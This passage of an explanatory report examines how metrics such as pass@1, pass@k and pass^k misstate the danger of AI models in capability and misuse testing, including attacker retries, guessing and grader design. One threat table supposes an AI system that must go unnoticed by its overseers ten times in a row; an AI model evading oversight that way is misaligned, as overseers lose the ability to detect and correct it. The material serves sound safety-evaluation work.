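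The method averages these estimates over a fixed set of questions and reports a credible interval, the range that probably contains the true average. Testers add attempts until the interval is narrow enough, and don't name a winner if two models' intervals overlap. Telling similar models apart can take many attempts. In a simulation with 30 questions, two models had true averages of 60.8% and 62.1%. The better model ranked first 84% of the time after 80 attempts per question, and 95% of the time after about 199.

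Bjarnason and colleagues recommend calculating in advance how many attempts are needed, using a standard method called power analysis. If an agent's overall score varies by 1.5 points from one round of testing to the next, testers need about nine rounds per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point difference between two agents.

*Don't Pass@k* argues for replacing pass@k because its own method gives stable rankings after fewer attempts. However, the paper judges each ranking by how well it matches the ranking on average success after many attempts, which favours methods based on averages. An actor who can retry cares about pass@k, and the models' true order on pass@k may differ from their order on average success.

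The default prior is also unsuitable for rare dangers. Suppose a model fails all ten attempts at each of 100 tasks. The method would estimate an average success rate of 8.3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 10%. But a model with an average success rate of even 0.3% would have at most a 5% chance of failing all 1,000 attempts. The method allows other priors, and testing for dangerous capabilities would require one that gives more weight to success rates near zero.

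### When attempts are not independent

These forecasts all assume that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. When attempts share a cause of success or failure, a forecast based on the average success rate is too high for pass@k and too low for pass^k.

For example, a model may have blind spots that depend on wording. Suppose it succeeds half the time with one wording in ten and never with the others, so its average success rate is 5%. Someone who tries ten different random wordings has a 40% chance of at least one success. Someone who picks one wording at random and repeats it ten times has only a 10% chance, because nine times out of ten the wording they pick never works. A tester who always uses the same wording may therefore see ten failures and badly underestimate the chance that an actor who varies it will succeed. The confidence limit of 26% would apply only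 to the wording tested.

Caching, in which a system stores an answer and returns it when the same request comes again, makes attempts completely dependent. Ten copies of one answer count as one attempt, so pass@10 and pass^10 both equal pass@1. If the cache is active only during testing, the test will underestimate pass@k and overestimate pass^k for real use. If it is active only in real use, the errors are reversed. Identical answers, such as the 1,000 that Thinking Machines got at temperature 0, would cause the same problem without a cache.

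A model's success rate can change with its settings. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview fixed 31.4% of software issues at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature 0, with the same agent software. A forecast based on attempts at one temperature would be wrong for the other, no matter how many attempts it used.

Agents that learn from failed attempts, like the adaptive attackers described earlier, usually succeed more often than a forecast based on attempts that each start fresh would predict. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude such agents. Suppose there are 20 ways to attack a system and only one works. An agent that picks at random each time has a 64% chance of finding it in 20 attempts, while an agent that remembers what it has tried is certain to find it. Memory can also hurt. If an agent wrongly notes that the right method failed, it may never try that method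 again, and the forecast will be too high.

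## How does the wrong metric misstate danger?

A score misstates danger when its assumptions differ from the real threat. The tester may have assumed too few attempts, a better success checker than the actor has, or the wrong number of required successes. The cases in this table are invented.

| Score the tester reports | Real threat | Chance of harm according to the score | Real chance of harm |
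|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1; attempts succeed 2% of the time | 200 attempts that the actor can check | 2% | 98% |
| pass@5; attempts succeed 0.1% of the time | 3,000 attempts that the actor can check | 0.5% | 95% |
| pass@10 for refusing; the model refuses half the time | An attacker who asks ten times | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| pass@10; attempts succeed 70% of the time | Harm that requires ten successes in a row | over 99.9% | 3% |
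| pass@50; attempts succeed 5% of the time | An actor who cannot tell which attempt worked | 92% | 5% |
| pass@10; the model guesses among four options | An actor who cannot check the answer | 94% | 25% |

The first three rows understate the danger and the last three overstate it.

### When a model looks too safe

In the first two rows, the tester counts too few attempts. In the second row, there is a 99.5% chance that all five attempts would fail, so the tester would probably report a score of zero.

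In the third row, the tester counts a refusal as a success but uses pass@k instead of pass^k, so one refusal in ten attempts is enough for a good score.

An average over many targets can also make a model look safer than it is. In Irregular's FrontierCyber test, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or just under 10%, and none of the nine hardest. But OpenAI reports that its finds included serious flaws that nobody had known about. One let users with read-only access change or delete data in a widely used database system. Another let a malicious app read other apps' private data on a common mobile operating system. A score of 10% gives no hint of how much damage a single success could do. (The older GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe flaws, so not all of this danger was new.)

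Some graders are stricter than an attacker would be. ExploitGym counts an exploit only if it uses the vulnerability the model was given. That is a fair way to test whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, but an attacker would accept any flaw that worked.

A score of zero may also mean that the test is broken. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) advises testers who see no passes in many trials to suspect the task or the grader before concluding that the model is incapable. Testers can check by running a known solution through the grader. In a test of dangerous abilities, testers who skip this check could conclude that a model is safe when the task is actually faulty.

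### When a model looks too dangerous

El Filali and Bedar give an example like the fourth row, in which an agent rebooks flights correctly 70% of the time. Its pass@3 is about 97%, but its chance of handling three requests in a row is only 34%. They call pass^k the true measure of whether an agent is ready to work without human supervision. Pass^k suits an airline, which is harmed by every wrong booking, but it would be a poor measure of misuse risk, because most attackers can tolerate some failures.

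In the fifth row, the benchmark's grader has the answers and the actor doesn't, so pass@50 is about 18 times too high.

Guessing, as in the last row, inflates pass@k when there are few possible answers. Suppose one model knows none of the answers to a four-option test and another knows half, and both guess the rest at random. They score 25% and 62.5% at pass@1, but 94% and 97% at pass@10, so the gap between them shrinks from 37.5 percentage points to about 3.

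For this reason, *INFUSER* (2026), which presents a method for training models to reason, leaves multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k results. Guessing can distort other measures too. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), which compares models by cost per correct answer, shows that a small model set to answer at random looked deceptively cheap on two multiple-choice tests.

Questions without listed options can have the same problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) used a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. A model with no special training in mathematics solved them all when given 8,192 attempts per problem. Picking at random from the 30 values would give a 97% chance of hitting the right one within 100 tries.

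The format of a danger test determines how much guessing helps. In one of OpenAI's virology tests, each question has four to ten statements, and the model must select all the true ones and no others. With four statements there are 15 possible selections, so ten random guesses would include the right one about half the time. With ten statements there are 1,023 possible selections, and the chance falls to 1%. In hacking tests where the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text, guessing is practically useless.

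A danger threshold set for one attempt can't simply be applied to several. OpenAI's protein-binding test, for example, has one correct protein among five and a threshold of 30%. A random guess would be right 20% of the time, which is below the threshold. With two tries, the chance would rise to 36%, and guesswork would count as dangerous.

Pass^k removes most of the effect of random guessing, since the chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row among four options is about one in a million. It doesn't remove the effect of a fixed habit, so a model that always answers "A" will score 25% on both pass@10 and pass^10 if "A" is correct for a quarter of the questions.

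Real models may have such habits. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) examines a test of simple deduction in which models work out which animal another animal fears. The questions fell into three groups by how models performed on them, and the groups largely matched which animal was the correct answer, such as "wolf" or "sheep". Part of the score therefore seems to reflect which animals a model tends to name.

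An actor who can check answers can use a model's lucky guess, but could also try all four options without the model. Gekker and colleagues distinguish absolute risk from marginal risk, which is the increase in risk that the AI system causes. If the model is only guessing, the marginal risk is zero, no matter how high its pass@10 is.

### One threshold and three threats

As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous if its chance of causing a certain harm is at least 50%. Version A of the model succeeds in 30% of attempts at the relevant task, and the later version B succeeds in 70%. The table gives the right score for each of three threats.

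| Threat | Score that fits | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker makes ten attempts offline and can check each one | pass@10 | 97%: dangerous | over 99.9%: dangerous |
| An attacker has one live try | pass@1 | 30%: below threshold | 70%: dangerous |
| An AI system must go unnoticed ten times in a row | pass^10 | 0.0006%: below threshold | 3%: below threshold |

If the developer used only one of these scores for all three threats, some of the six verdicts would be wrong:

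- Pass@10 would give three false alarms: version A for the live try, and both versions for the AI system that has to go unnoticed.
- Pass^10 would miss three dangers: both versions for the offline attack, and version B for the live try.
- Pass@1 would make one mistake of each kind. It would miss the danger of version A in the offline attack and raise a false alarm about version B going unnoticed.

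Pass@10 reaches 50% when a model's success rate per attempt is 6.7%, while pass^10 doesn't reach 50% until that rate is 93.3%. If a score of 50% counts as dangerous, any model with a success rate between those two is dangerous by pass@10 but safe by pass^10.

Even when the metric matches the threat, evaluators still need to set a threshold that reflects how severe the harm would be. A 30% chance of a minor theft may be tolerable, while a 30% chance of a deadly epidemic is not. Gekker and colleagues argue that evaluators should agree on thresholds when they design a test, before they see the results. The same should apply to the metric and to k, since a developer who chose them afterwards could pick the ones that gave the result it wanted.

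### Progress that a score can miss

A developer who compares successive models using only one of the two metrics may also miss a change in danger. On a single task, raising the success rate from 0 to 20% adds 0.89 to pass@10, and raising it from 20% to 100% adds only 0.11. For pass^10, raising the rate from 0 to 80% adds only 0.11, and raising it from 80% to 100% adds 0.89.

Dragoi and colleagues prove a general version of this for pass@k, using Cover@τ, the share of tasks on which the success rate is at least τ:

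pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ

Pass@k is thus a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. As k grows, more of the weight falls on thresholds near zero. The same reasoning gives a formula for pass^k, with most of the weight near 1:

pass^k = ∫₀¹ kτ^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ

Once a model can sometimes solve every task, pass@k has little room to rise, even if the model becomes far more reliable. On The Last Ones, the first version of Claude Mythos Preview completed three attacks in ten attempts and an early version of Claude Opus 5 completed eight, but both had the same "solved at least once" score.

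Pass^k can hide the opposite change. Suppose the model before version A never succeeded at the task. Its pass^10 would be zero and version A's would be 0.0006%, so the developer would see almost no difference, even though the offline attacker's chance of success had risen from zero to 97%.

Averages can also hide new abilities, though less completely. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, GPT-5.6 Sol's average success rate was only about three percentage points higher than GPT-5.5's, but Sol solved one more of the 11 scenarios. For an attacker facing that scenario, the new success matters more than the small rise in the average.

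Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model for answers that pass an automatic check, can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends reporting pass@k at several values of k from 1 to 256.

Dragoi and colleagues suspect that much of the untrained model's advantage at large k comes from guessing, which is plausible for mathematics problems with few possible answers. But *INFUSER* reports a similar crossover on BBEH, a reasoning test chosen because its answers are too varied for guessing to help much. Training made answers more consistent but less diverse, and the trained and untrained models' pass@k curves crossed at k = 4.

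If dangerous tasks behave the same way, a developer who looks only at pass@1 might judge the untrained version safer to release, even though an attacker with hundreds of attempts might do better with that version.

### Should testers always use pass@k for danger?

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union, wrote *Best Practice* (2026) for outside evaluators. This official guidance notes that pass@k, a majority vote and an average measure different things, and tells evaluators to pick the one that fits their purpose and document it. It suggests, for example, average accuracy for typical performance and "worst-case statistics" for risk. In a hacking test, the worst case for the public is the model's best performance, so this advice points towards pass@k.

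The argument for always using pass@k is that missing a danger is usually worse than raising a false alarm. For any one task, pass@k is never lower than pass@1 or pass^k. One developer takes a similar view in its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which says testers should extrapolate from their own resources to those of the actors in the threat model. The review gives this part of the framework 75% and asks the developer to state what resources it assumes those actors have, which for pass@k would mean stating k.

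OpenAI takes a different precaution in its multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge. Besides the ordinary score, it calculates a second score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. GPT-5.4 scored 65% on the first and 83.8% on the second, so the way refusals were counted determined whether it exceeded the 80% danger threshold.

The main objection to pass@k is that a large enough k makes almost every model look dangerous. With 1,000 attempts and a 50% threshold, a model is flagged if its success rate per attempt is above 0.07%. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict tests can lead to needless restrictions on useful models and make people lose trust in evaluations, so they may ignore a real danger later.

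Cost is another problem because the unbiased formula requires at least k attempts per task. At the $30 Heelan paid for a full-length run, 1,000 attempts at one task would cost $30,000.

Using pass@k as a precaution therefore makes sense only if k is based on a plausible actor's budget. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes that testers match their effort to the actor they have in mind and register that choice in advance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety testing, recommends reporting attack success at numbers of attempts fixed beforehand. It adds that results for different numbers of attempts measure different things, so readers should not compare them as if they were the same metric.

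### Is pass@1 enough?

Another option is to report only pass@1, with the number of runs and the margin of error. This is simple, uses every attempt, and measures the danger correctly when an attacker has one try or a fraudster has many victims.

*Don't Pass@k* makes the strongest case for averages. It ranks 11 models on four sets of competition mathematics problems, with up to 80 attempts per question. On two of the sets, rankings by pass@k often failed to settle within 80 attempts. On the other two, they settled after about 70 and 49 attempts on average, compared with 44 and 27 for rankings by average success. But because the paper treats the ranking by average success as the correct one, these results are weak evidence about what a persistent attacker could achieve.

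Even pass@1 can take many runs to measure precisely. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that with typical variation between runs, testers need 36 runs per agent to detect a one-percentage-point improvement. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, that would be 18,000 attempts per agent. They acknowledge that this is hard for academic groups, but argue that decisions based on noisy results cost more in the long run.

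Adding runs makes pass@1 more precise but doesn't show how the successes are spread across tasks. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to the American standards agency's draft guidance on testing, explains that this matters because an operator can plan around a model that always fails the same tasks, but not one that fails different tasks each time. The comment asks evaluators to report how much results vary between runs on each task. Bjarnason and colleagues similarly want testers to report pass@k and pass^k alongside pass@1.

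### Publishing the counts

Testers could avoid much of this dispute by publishing how many times the model succeeded at each task. Readers could then calculate pass@k or pass^k for any k up to the number of attempts.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) recommends that benchmark operators publish a file with one row for each agent and task. It says most operators don't provide results in this detail, though the file would need only what testers already compute. However, the proposed format has a single column for the outcome. To be useful here, the file would instead need the number of attempts and the number of successes.

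*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* calls for testers to publish the questions and the models' responses as well. The researchers have built an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to show that this is possible. They concede that converting and checking the data takes work, and that a shared archive needs long-term upkeep.

Published questions could end up in models' training data and spoil the test. To reduce this risk, testers could keep some questions back, give access only to approved researchers, or delay publication.

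There is a stronger objection to publishing results on dangerous capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that publishing studies of AI help with weapons development could spread harmful information or break national security laws and treaties. Much of the relevant data is classified. A criminal could use a list of the weapon-making steps that a model reliably gets right to decide when to trust the model, even if the list left out the answers.

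But calculating pass@k and pass^k doesn't require knowing what the tasks were. It is enough to know how many tasks had each number of successes. Here is an invented result for 20 tasks with five attempts each:

| Successes in five attempts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 10 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

A reader can calculate from these six numbers that pass@1 is 30%, pass@3 is 42%, pass@5 is 50% and pass^5 is 20%. The table doesn't show which tasks the model solved, so a developer could publish such a table even for a biological weapons test.

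Outsiders couldn't use such a table to find broken tasks or signs of guessing, so approved researchers would still need to see the full results. The table also wouldn't show how the attempts were made. *EvalSafetyGap* asks testers of a model's defences to state how they generated the attacks, who or what judged them, when they stopped, and whether the attempts depended on one another. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests, finds little consistency in the details that developers and government institutes now provide. Without those details, two developers could publish identical tables for very different tests, for example if one allowed ten minutes per attempt and the other ten hours.
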